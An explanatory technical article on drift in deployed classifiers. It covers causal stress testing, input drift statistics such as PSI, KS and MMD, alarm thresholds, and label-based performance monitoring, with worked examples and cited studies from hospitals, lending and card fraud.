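# Causal stress tests and statistical drift monitoring for deployed classifiers

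## How the data behind a classifier can change

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as malignant or benign tumours, borrowers who will repay or default, and genuine or fraudulent card payments. Developers fit it to past records that contain the answer, then use it on new cases. It performs well as long as the new cases resemble the old ones, but often they stop doing so. Hospitals take in different patients and buy new equipment, lenders face recessions, and fraudsters change their methods. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was fitted to and the data it is now used on. Drift is distribution shift that happens over time.

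Two families of methods deal with the problem. Drift monitoring compares a deployed classifier's recent inputs or errors with those from a reference period. Causal stress testing starts with a model of how the data are generated, deliberately changes one part of it, and measures how well the classifier performs on the resulting data. Both use a few ideas from statistics and causal inference, which one hospital example can introduce.

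### A hospital classifier and its scores

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that estimates whether a patient has a certain disease. It uses the patient's age, whether a clinician ordered a particular laboratory test, and the test result if there is one. Clinicians tend to test people who look ill, so the order itself is evidence of the disease, even before the result is known.

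In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common tests, whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, was significantly associated with three-year survival. In a comparison of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did for 118. Sicker patients also have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of a standard physical-status scale had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, the healthiest.

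Statisticians write X for all the inputs together and Y for the outcome. The label is the true outcome, here whether the patient has the disease, and a hospital scores the prediction against it. Labels may take days or years to arrive, and this wait is called the label delay.

Most classifiers produce a probability, which the user compares with a decision threshold. The threshold reflects a judgement about how harmful false positives are relative to false negatives. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to perform advanced surgery when this probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated.

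Precision and recall measure a classifier's mistakes at a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease (medical papers call it positive predictive value). Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Many papers combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean.

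A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of patients with an estimated risk of 30% have the disease. It can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher estimate than a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91 in a group of 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

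Drift can worsen any of these scores. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives an example from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. The developers trained it on admissions from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to admissions from 2017 to 2019. At a threshold of 10%, for every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis than it had in 2008 to 2010, a drop in recall of about nine percentage points. It also raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

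### Covariate, concept and label shift

The standard vocabulary splits the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which cases turn up, and P(Y|X) gives the chance of the outcome for a case with given inputs.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is another word for an input). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. A 75-year-old with a given test result has the same risk as before, but there are more 75-year-olds. The classifier may still perform worse, because it had few such patients to learn from.

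Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). In a recession, for example, borrowers may be more likely to default than borrowers with the same income and credit history were a year earlier. A credit model trained on the earlier data will then understate the risk, even if the new applications resemble the old ones. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes a worse case in which fraudsters change their schemes but keep the statistical profile of legitimate payments, so that P(X) hardly changes.

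Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall rate of the outcome, while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, two hospitals may see a disease at different rates even though it produces the same symptoms in both. If a classifier flags 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is two thirds at a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease. At a hospital where 5% have it, precision falls to about 30%, while recall stays at 80%.

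These categories overlap. When P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed, Bayes' rule implies that both P(X) and P(Y|X) will generally change, so label shift is a different way of factoring the same joint distribution. Butler and colleagues judge that mixtures of these shifts are the normal case in healthcare.

The first wave of COVID-19 shows how hard it can be to classify a real shift in data. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, which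 looks like covariate shift. But the new virus may also have changed how likely sepsis was for a patient with a given set of vital signs. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, and alert counts alone cannot show whether that relationship changed.

### Causal graphs, mechanisms and interventions

The notation P(X) and P(Y|X) groups age, test order and test result together as inputs. A causal graph separates them in a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the hospital example, age has arrows to disease and test order because older people are more likely to fall ill and clinicians take age into account. Disease has an arrow to test order, which represents the symptoms that a clinician sees but the data set omits. Disease and test order both have arrows to test result because the disease affects the measured value, and there is no value unless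 a test is ordered.

Each variable has a mechanism, the process that sets it given its direct causes. The graph then yields a finer split of the joint distribution, with one factor per mechanism:

P(age) · P(disease | age) · P(order | age, disease) · P(result | order, disease)

A structural causal model also supplies an equation and a noise term for every variable. For example, the equation for whether a clinician orders a test takes the patient's age and disease status as inputs, and the noise term covers everything else that influences the clinician. With these equations, a computer can generate artificial patients one variable at a time. It draws an age, uses it to draw disease status, uses both to decide whether a test is ordered, and continues through the remaining variables, following the arrows.

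In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) give this split special treatment because they assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, but the physics linking altitude to temperature is nearly the same in both countries. P(altitude) therefore differs between them, while P(temperature | altitude) barely does. If the same data are split into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), that stability disappears. The assumption is reasonable for many physical processes, but it needs checking in a hospital, where a crisis can change the patients and the staff's habits in the same week.

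An intervention is a deliberate change to one mechanism that leaves the others as they were. A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, as when a rule requires every patient to get the test. A soft intervention changes the equation that determines the variable, or the noise in that equation, as when guidance makes clinicians quicker to order the test. Analysts model unplanned changes the same way.

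### Seeing a test order and forcing one

Schölkopf and colleagues use umbrellas to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. Similarly, an order for a medical test can be evidence that a patient is ill, but cancelling the order does not treat the illness.

In a group of 1,000 patients of the same age, 200 have the disease. Clinicians order the blood test for 70% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, which makes 140 and 160 patients. Of the 300 patients with an order, 47% are ill, compared with 9% of the 700 without one. If the hospital instead orders the test for all 1,000 patients, 20% of those with an order are ill, because ordering the test doesn't cause the disease. Causal inference uses the notation "do" to distinguish the two cases. P(disease | order) is 47%, whereas P(disease | do(order)) is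 20%.

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a well-known model for predicting death from pneumonia. Patients with asthma died less often in the training data because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care, so the model gave them a lower risk. The original study was meant to help decide whom to admit, and the lower estimate would have been dangerously wrong for patients still waiting on that decision.

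### One new policy, two statistical changes

Now suppose the hospital encourages testing without requiring it, and clinicians start to order the test for 80% of ill patients and 60% of healthy ones.

| | Old policy | New policy | Test for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Patients with a test order | 30% | 64% | 100% |
| Chance of disease given an order | 47% | 25% | 20% |
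| Chance of disease given no order | 9% | 11% | no such patients |

Only the ordering mechanism has changed; the patients, their illnesses and the laboratory are the same. Yet P(X) has changed, because twice as many patients have an order, and so has P(Y|X), because an order is now much weaker evidence of disease. Among patients with an order, the odds of disease before the test result is known have dropped from 140:160 to 160:480, which lowers the odds for every possible result. A test value that used to indicate a 50% chance of disease now indicates about 28%. The old classifier will overestimate the risk of nearly two thirds of the hospital's patients.

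So "covariate shift" is the wrong name for this event, and "concept shift" describes only half of it. Thams and colleagues likewise note that methods that hold P(Y|X) fixed do not apply to a change in testing policy. P(Y|X) changes here because the causal graph has an arrow from disease to test order. If clinicians had ordered tests by age alone and the hospital had only moved the age limit, P(Y|X) would have stayed the same and the change would have been pure covariate shift.

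An analyst can also go wrong by choosing a statistical change that doesn't correspond to a change in any single mechanism. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) looked for the conditions under which a real diagnostic model did worst. When they let the whole distribution of inputs vary, the worst case had a markedly different mix of patient ages. A new testing policy wouldn't change patients' ages, and the ages did stay the same when the researchers let only test ordering vary, given what clinicians knew about the patient. Thams and colleagues show that the mix of ages can shift again if the analyst leaves age out of the ordering mechanism and changes only P(order | disease). Such a conditional shift represents a policy change only if the analyst includes the variables that influence both the order and what follows from it. This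 is hard in practice because hospital records omit much of what clinicians notice.

Changes in testing practice can shift live data, though even an obvious change may not. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records from seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the number of tests for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and for D-dimer (a marker of blood clots) changed, and the data shifted measurably each time. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Two other hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version, and the researchers found no shift.

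### What a hospital might want to know

A drift monitor checks for changes in data that have already arrived, and using one requires no theory of where the data come from. A causal stress test can estimate how a change would affect the classifier before the change happens, but the user has to specify the change and trust the causal model. For this reason, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) presents scenario-based stress tests as a complement to statistical monitoring.

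When a classifier has already failed, the third question is which change caused the failure. A fall in precision at the example hospital could come from younger patients, a new testing policy or a recalibrated laboratory instrument, or several of these in the same month. The remedy depends on the cause. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that loses accuracy at a second hospital, where the inputs visibly differ. Investigators try the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training records that resemble the new patients. It barely helps, because the second hospital uses different monitoring equipment that produces different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

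## Monitoring inputs without outcome labels

A bank can check its credit model's estimates only after borrowers have had time to default. If it approves 100 customers with an average estimated 12-month default risk of 5%, it must wait a year to learn whether about five of them defaulted. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how banks check in the meantime whether their current customers still resemble the ones they built the model on. This check is an input monitor, which compares recent inputs, or the predictions computed from them, with a reference sample and needs no labels.

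Systematic monitoring of any kind is rare for medical AI. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### From reference sample to alarm

The operator chooses a reference sample, usually the development data or data from a later period in which the classifier worked well, and compares it with a window of recent cases, such as the past week's or the latest 1,000. A statistic measures the difference between the two samples, and an alarm goes off if it passes a threshold. The comparison repeats as the window moves forward. After an alarm, staff look for what changed in the data, and they may label some recent cases to check whether the classifier still works.

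A fixed reference dataset shows how far the data have moved since development. A rolling one, such as the month before last, helps detect sudden changes but can miss slow ones, because the reference drifts along with the data. It also picks up seasonal changes, so a shop that compares December with October will get an alarm every year.

Dolin and colleagues treat each comparison as a two-sample hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, and the p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

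### Measuring the difference

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three income bands. In the reference sample, 30% had low incomes, 50% middle and 20% high. Last month the shares were 20%, 50% and 30%. The reference share of band j is qⱼ, and its recent share is pⱼ.

The population stability index (PSI), the usual choice in banking, is

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. Here the PSI is 0.08.

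The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic uses cumulative shares. If F(x) is the share of cases with a value of x or less, then

D = maxₓ |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

The share of applicants in the low band fell from 30% to 20%, and the share in the low or middle band fell from 80% to 70%, so D is 0.10. The KS statistic works on continuous values without banding, but the values must have an order. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, it does not suit a variable such as application channel (branch, online or phone).

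Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each sample with the average of the two, mⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ)/2:

JS = ½ Σⱼ pⱼ · ln(pⱼ / mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ qⱼ · ln(qⱼ / mⱼ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. For the lender it is 0.01, though some software reports its square root, 0.10. It stays finite when a band is empty in one of the samples, whereas PSI becomes infinite. The same change in the applicants gives 0.08, 0.10 or 0.01 depending on the statistic, so a threshold chosen for one does not work for another.

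### Images and combinations of inputs

Statistics computed on one variable at a time can miss a change in how variables are related. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are old, and clinicians give a certain test only to them. If clinicians switch to testing only the young patients, the share of patients who are old and the share who are tested both stay at 50%.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables at once. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two cases, typically close to 1 for near-identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. Its square is

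MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the inputs haven't changed, a recent case is about as similar to the reference cases as they are to one another, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. To judge whether a value is large, the analyst pools the two samples, shuffles them into two new groups many times and recalculates the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original. Dolin and colleagues recommend MMD for data with many dimensions, but warn that it needs a suitable kernel.

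An analyst can also monitor inputs by their reconstruction error. This involves fitting a compression method to the reference data, compressing and rebuilding each new case, and measuring the gap between the original and the copy. One such method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the reference data vary most. If taller people in the reference sample are also heavier, PCA can summarise height and weight fairly well with a single number. A tall but very light patient will then have a large reconstruction error. However, an exceptionally tall and heavy patient may have a small error, because that patient is unusual only along the direction that PCA keeps.

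Hotelling's T² covers that case, since it measures how far a point lies from the average along the directions kept. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) applied it to chest X-rays from British hospitals, after a neural network had turned each image into a list of numbers. Most of the outliers had fixable problems with image quality. The threshold was just above the 90th percentile of the images' own distances, so a little under a tenth of them would count as outliers even without drift. The team, which included staff of the monitoring platform's vendor, did not assess diagnostic accuracy, so the study does not show whether the classifiers made more mistakes on these images. It has input results for only one of its two hospital trusts, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the researchers extracted the other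 trust's data too late.

Luis and colleagues also monitored predictions. For each finding, such as a suspected abnormality in the lung, they estimated how often the software should report it given the patients' age and sex. They then added up the evidence, scan by scan, that the odds of a positive report had doubled or halved. They used 5,000 simulated runs to set each alarm limit so that a false alarm had about a 5% chance. They detected drift in few of the findings.

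### Where to put the threshold

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. Solozobov describes 0.2 as the usual alarm level in financial services and notes that this threshold has no known error rate.

Fixed PSI levels don't account for sample size. Even without drift, a small sample differs from the reference by chance. With k bands, n recent cases and a large reference sample, the average PSI from chance alone is about (k − 1)/n. For ten bands and 50 cases that is 0.18, close to the alarm level of 0.2. For 10,000 cases it is 0.0009, so a PSI far below 0.2 can reflect a real change in the population. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) finds that banks following the usual PSI levels would rebuild models too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are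 large.

A bank can instead set the threshold by simulation. In the procedure that du Pisanie and colleagues describe, a computer draws many samples of the current size from the reference proportions and calculates the PSI of each. The 95th percentile of these values becomes the alarm level. This solves the problem with small samples, but in large ones even trivial changes become statistically significant. If the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, but few banks would rebuild a model over such a small change. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore propose an effect size that does not depend on the number of customers. In this case it is 0.01, well below their suggested cut-off of 0.1.

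### Window size and repeated tests

A longer window makes small changes easier to detect but delays the alarm. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested how sample size affects detection using chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They replaced a growing share of one sample, up to half, with X-rays of men. With 500 images in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000 images, which a small clinic may need months to take, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40%.

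Short windows also cause false alarms if the threshold does not allow for them. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features, drawing every day's cases from the reference data so that any alarm was false. With a threshold of 0.2, the PSI monitor behaved as follows, averaged over five runs:

| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
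|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

KS and MMD tests at the 5% level averaged no more than 0.4 false-alarm days at any batch size. That is suspiciously low, since even one such test should give a false alarm on about 1.5 days out of 30, so an operator should not count on matching it. Singh then shifted the ages of the people in this data set by up to 20 years. The KS test detected up to 90% of the drift days. MMD with default settings detected almost none, perhaps because changing one feature out of 14 barely alters the overall similarity between cases.

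Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a monitor tests 50 independent features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Testing a single feature every day for a month gives a 79% chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 50 features is tested at the 0.1% level. This keeps the overall rate below 5% but makes real changes harder to detect, especially when features are strongly correlated. For monitoring with no fixed end date, Solozobov points to sequential tests that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks the results.

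False alarms also complicate comparisons between monitors, because a more sensitive setting catches more drift but raises more false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026), a benchmark mostly of detectors that use labels, therefore compares its detectors twice, once at their default settings and once after tuning each on drift-free data until it raises no false alarms, where such a setting exists.

### A worked example with two values

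In a simple example, a classifier has one input X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome Y is 1 in 80% of cases with X = 1 and in 20% of cases with X = 0. The classifier predicts Y = X and is right 80% of the time. The table shows two possible changes.

| | Before | Concept shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X=1), also the share of positive predictions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
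| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| P(Y=1 given X=0) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| P(Y=1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| PSI of X | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

In the concept shift, the error rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the distributions of inputs and predictions stay the same. P(Y) is also unchanged, so a lender who learned the overall default rate would still not detect the shift.

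In the covariate shift, PSI = 0.4 · ln(0.9/0.5) − 0.4 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.88, more than four times the usual alarm level of 0.2. Yet accuracy stays at 80%, because the classifier is equally accurate for both values of X. An operator who treated PSI as a measure of harm would retrain this classifier unnecessarily and leave the failed one in use.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the change

The example is not a quirk of PSI. Suppose a monitor calculates any statistic T from n recent inputs and raises an alarm when T exceeds a threshold c. The chance of an alarm,

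P(T(x₁, …, xₙ) > c)

depends only on the distribution of the inputs. If P(X) has not changed, that chance equals the false-alarm rate, whatever has happened to P(Y|X). A larger sample or a cleverer statistic makes no difference. Predictions do not help either, because the classifier computes them from the same inputs. Lafrance and colleagues met the same problem when they ran input monitors on simulated causal drift.

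Adding a second classifier doesn't solve this problem, because if P(X) is unchanged and neither model has learned from new labels, the two will disagree exactly as often as before. Solozobov nevertheless rates disagreement between models as moderately good at revealing concept shift.

Here X means all the variables the monitor uses, which may include some that the classifier ignores. A bank could include customer complaints or the number of decisions that staff override. These can help because they carry some information about outcomes, so they are rough labels.

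Many real concept shifts also change the inputs. When the hospital in the earlier example encouraged testing, the share of patients with a test order rose from 30% to 64%, which gives a PSI of 0.48 and a clear alarm. The alarm would not show whether P(Y|X) had also changed, because a hospital that tests by age alone could raise the share just as much by lowering its age limit, without changing P(Y|X).

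du Pisanie and colleagues describe a similar trap in lending. A credit model may treat more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender then checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody is more likely to default. A stability statistic cannot distinguish this from the arrival of customers who really are riskier.

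### Assumptions that restore some detection

Unlabelled data become more informative if the operator can assume something about the shift. The clearest case is label shift, where P(X|Y) stays fixed. The earlier example classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so if a share π of patients are ill, then

share flagged = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.70π

At a hospital where 20% of patients are ill, the classifier flags 24%. If the share flagged falls to 13.5%, the equation gives π, the share of patients who are ill, as 5%, and precision must have dropped from two thirds to about 30%. The hospital can detect this serious drop without any new labels. The method works because the classifier flags ill and healthy patients at different rates; if the rates were equal, the share flagged would not depend on π.

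The calculation is reliable only if P(X|Y) is stable. In the two-value example, the concept shift cuts P(X=1 given Y=1) from 0.8 to 0.6, which violates this assumption. Half the predictions are still positive, so the same calculation would wrongly indicate no change. Unlabelled data can sometimes refute the assumption. If the hospital's classifier flagged only 5% of patients, for example, no value of π would fit. But any share from 10% to 80% fits some π, even if a faulty instrument caused the shift in that share.

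If P(Y|X) stays fixed instead, as in covariate shift, an operator can use old labelled cases to estimate accuracy on the new inputs, which is a form of performance monitoring. Another assumption is that when the concept changes, more cases fall near the classifier's decision boundary, where an operator can count them. Solozobov warns that this fails against fraudsters who design payments to look ordinary.

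### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

Real drift is more complicated than the two-value example, and the X-ray study by Kore and colleagues includes a large natural case. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 and a classifier for 14 findings. One monitor reduced each image to 512 numbers and applied MMD to them. Another applied MMD to the classifier's 14 outputs, and a third used both sets of numbers together.

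In March 2020, previously uncommon lung patterns became frequent, while patients with other illnesses stayed away. The combined monitor detected the start of the first COVID-19 wave and, after a delay, its end, but the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect data drift. The result also means that a hospital could get a correct drift alarm while its classifier ranks patients about as well as before.

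There are two reasons to be cautious about that stability. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, but F1 for individual findings changed more. Also, the labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and that software could become less accurate when the reports change.

Sensitivity varied widely between groups of patients. The combined monitor detected the change when the researchers replaced 5% of the images in a sample with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. Inpatients were easier to detect than outpatients even though they were the majority, which counts against the researchers' initial suspicion that rare groups are easier to detect. Where labels are slow or expensive, they suggest using an input alarm to decide when to obtain them.

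### Drift injected into card payments

Solozobov tested input monitoring on 590,540 online card transactions over 182 days, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The first 30 days served as the reference period and as training data for a simple classifier. Solozobov altered the five later windows in three ways and combined several monitors into one score. An altered window counted as detected if its score fell more than 0.05 below the score for the unaltered data.

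| Alteration | Windows detected |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to three features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added and some labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Fraudulent payments relabelled as legitimate, features untouched | 0 of 5 |

The relabelling cut the classifier's F1 from 0.162 in the first altered window to 0.008 in the last, while the monitors' readings matched those for unaltered data. The readings had to match because they are calculated from features, which the relabelling did not change. The result therefore illustrates the argument about unlabelled data but does not test it. The relabelling also lowered the fraud rate from 3.6% to 0.2%, so P(Y) shifted too.

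The windows with added noise are more informative. In the first, F1 was 0.179 with noise and 0.178 without, so the noise had not lowered F1. By the fifth window the noise was much stronger, and F1 was 0.123 with it and 0.142 without. The feature-drift signal was at its maximum from the first window onward, so it could not be used to tell when the noise began to lower F1.

### Equal shifts, unequal losses

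Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain classification tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained models on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them on orders from February to July, and tested them on later orders. Each model returned a set of possible answers designed to include the right one 90% of the time. The main measure was coverage, which is how often the set included the right answer.

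Five of the tasks used the same order-level inputs, so their input shift was identical. By Lee's measure, half the inputs shifted between training and testing and the rest did not, for a mean KS statistic of 0.50. The losses were nothing like equal:

| Outcome to predict | Fall in coverage (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 77.1 | +4.0 |
| Shipping conditions | 71.6 | +11.9 |
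| Sales group | 71.2 | +1.0 |
| Delivery terms | 8.5 | +7.6 |
| Sales office | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The other three tasks had the same mean KS, 0.86, but their accuracy changed by −8.7, +13.1 and +63.4 points. Accuracy can rise under shift if the later period contains more of the common, easily predicted classes. Coverage can fall at the same time because it depends on how well the model's probabilities match those in the calibration period.

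PSI, MMD and a test that trains a classifier to tell old data from new each flagged a shift in all eight tasks. Their scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. The fact that PSI flagged every task tells us little, because Lee used a threshold of 0.002, one fiftieth of the conventional 0.1.

Lee traces much of the difference to which inputs each model depends on. For shipping conditions and sales group, the most important input was the sales document number, and almost none of the numbers in the training data appeared again in the test period. The sales-office model relied heavily on the sales organisation, the seller's unit that handles the sale, and 61% of all the values recorded for that input appeared in both periods. The type of model also mattered. On the shipping task, coverage fell by 71.6 points with LightGBM, a program for building decision-tree models,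 but by only 1.1 points in a single run with CatBoost, another such program. Both models had the same inputs and therefore the same KS statistic.

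## Monitoring performance when labels are late or missing

Five of Lee's supply-chain tasks had identical input shifts but very different losses. An operator therefore has to measure a classifier's mistakes to know whether it has become worse. A performance monitor does this by tracking the error rate, precision or a similar score over time. If labels arrive promptly, the main difficulty is telling a real decline from chance, but if they arrive late or for only a few cases, the operator has to wait or estimate the score.

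### How many labels a test needs

Suppose a hospital's classifier has a precision of 0.78, so 78 of every 100 patients it flags have the disease, and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 0.70. Staff follow up n flagged patients and test the null hypothesis that precision is still 0.78. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. For a one-sided test,

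n = [(1.645 · √(0.78 · 0.22) + 0.842 · √(0.70 · 0.30)) / (0.78 − 0.70)]² ≈ 178

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a fall half as large, to 0.74, would take about 690 labelled patients.

This calculation assumes the old precision is known exactly. If the hospital has to estimate it from a reference sample of the same size, it needs about 371 flagged patients in each sample. A fall in recall is even harder to detect, because staff must also find out how many of the unflagged patients were ill, and hospitals often have no reason to test them.

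### Repeated tests and the CUSUM chart

As with input monitors, repeated tests make a false alarm more likely. A hospital that flags 10 patients a day and tests each new batch of 178 flagged patients has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Repeatedly checking a growing sample causes the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated sequences of up to 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes from a process that never changed. They calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound on the average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they calculated it once per sequence, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

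Control charts are built for repeated checking. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence of a decline case by case:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

The weight wₜ is the logarithm of the ratio of the latest outcome's probability at the bad level to its probability at the good level. For the hospital, a false positive adds ln(0.30/0.22) = 0.31, and a true positive subtracts 0.11. While precision is 0.78, the sum falls by an average of 0.016 per flagged patient and keeps returning to zero. At 0.70, it rises by an average of 0.017. The floor at zero keeps the sum from falling so far during a long good period that it would hide a later decline.

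Raising the limit h reduces false alarms but delays detection. With h = 4, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm per 3,800 flagged patients, or roughly one a year at 10 flagged patients a day. The chart would detect the fall to 0.70 after about 190 flagged patients on average.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compares several such schemes on simulated and real model histories. When any change in accuracy counted as a deviation, the CUSUM schemes did best and kept the false-alarm rate near the intended 5%. Repeated t-tests without a correction had a far higher false-alarm rate. When only changes larger than a set tolerance counted, a corrected t-test and another scheme were more reliable than CUSUM.

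### Testing whether the loss is still tolerable

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that limits the chance of ever giving one, however long it runs. The test also ignores declines in performance that the operator considers too small to matter.

The operator chooses a loss, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. The risk R is the expected loss, which in this case is the error rate. The null hypothesis is that the current risk is tolerable:

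H₀: R_now ≤ R_reference + ε

Here ε is the largest acceptable increase, for example five percentage points. Dolin and colleagues propose the same kind of hypothesis for clinical AI, with a tolerance based on a clinically meaningful drop in performance.

From a labelled reference sample, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound U on the old risk. As labelled cases arrive, the operator updates a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the current risk and raises an alarm when

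Lₜ > U + ε

The lower bound has to be valid at all times. An ordinary 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at any one check, whereas this one has a chance of at most, say, 2.5% of ever being wrong, so it is wider. If U also has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but it holds for any kind of shift.

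Using U delays the alarm. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 reference cases, which put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of five points, the lower bound on the current risk had to exceed that measured rate by about 7.5 points to trigger the alarm.

They also tested the method on images of handwritten digits, which they blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with zigzags. The classifier was trained on clean images, and the alarm condition was a 10-point rise in its error rate. Only the sideways shift consistently caused alarms, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. In a second test, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. An input monitor could have raised an alarm for all of these changes.

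When the data keep changing, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long good period can hide a later decline. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 cases and 20% from then on. The running average reaches 15% only after another 1,000 cases, even if the operator knows every error rate exactly.

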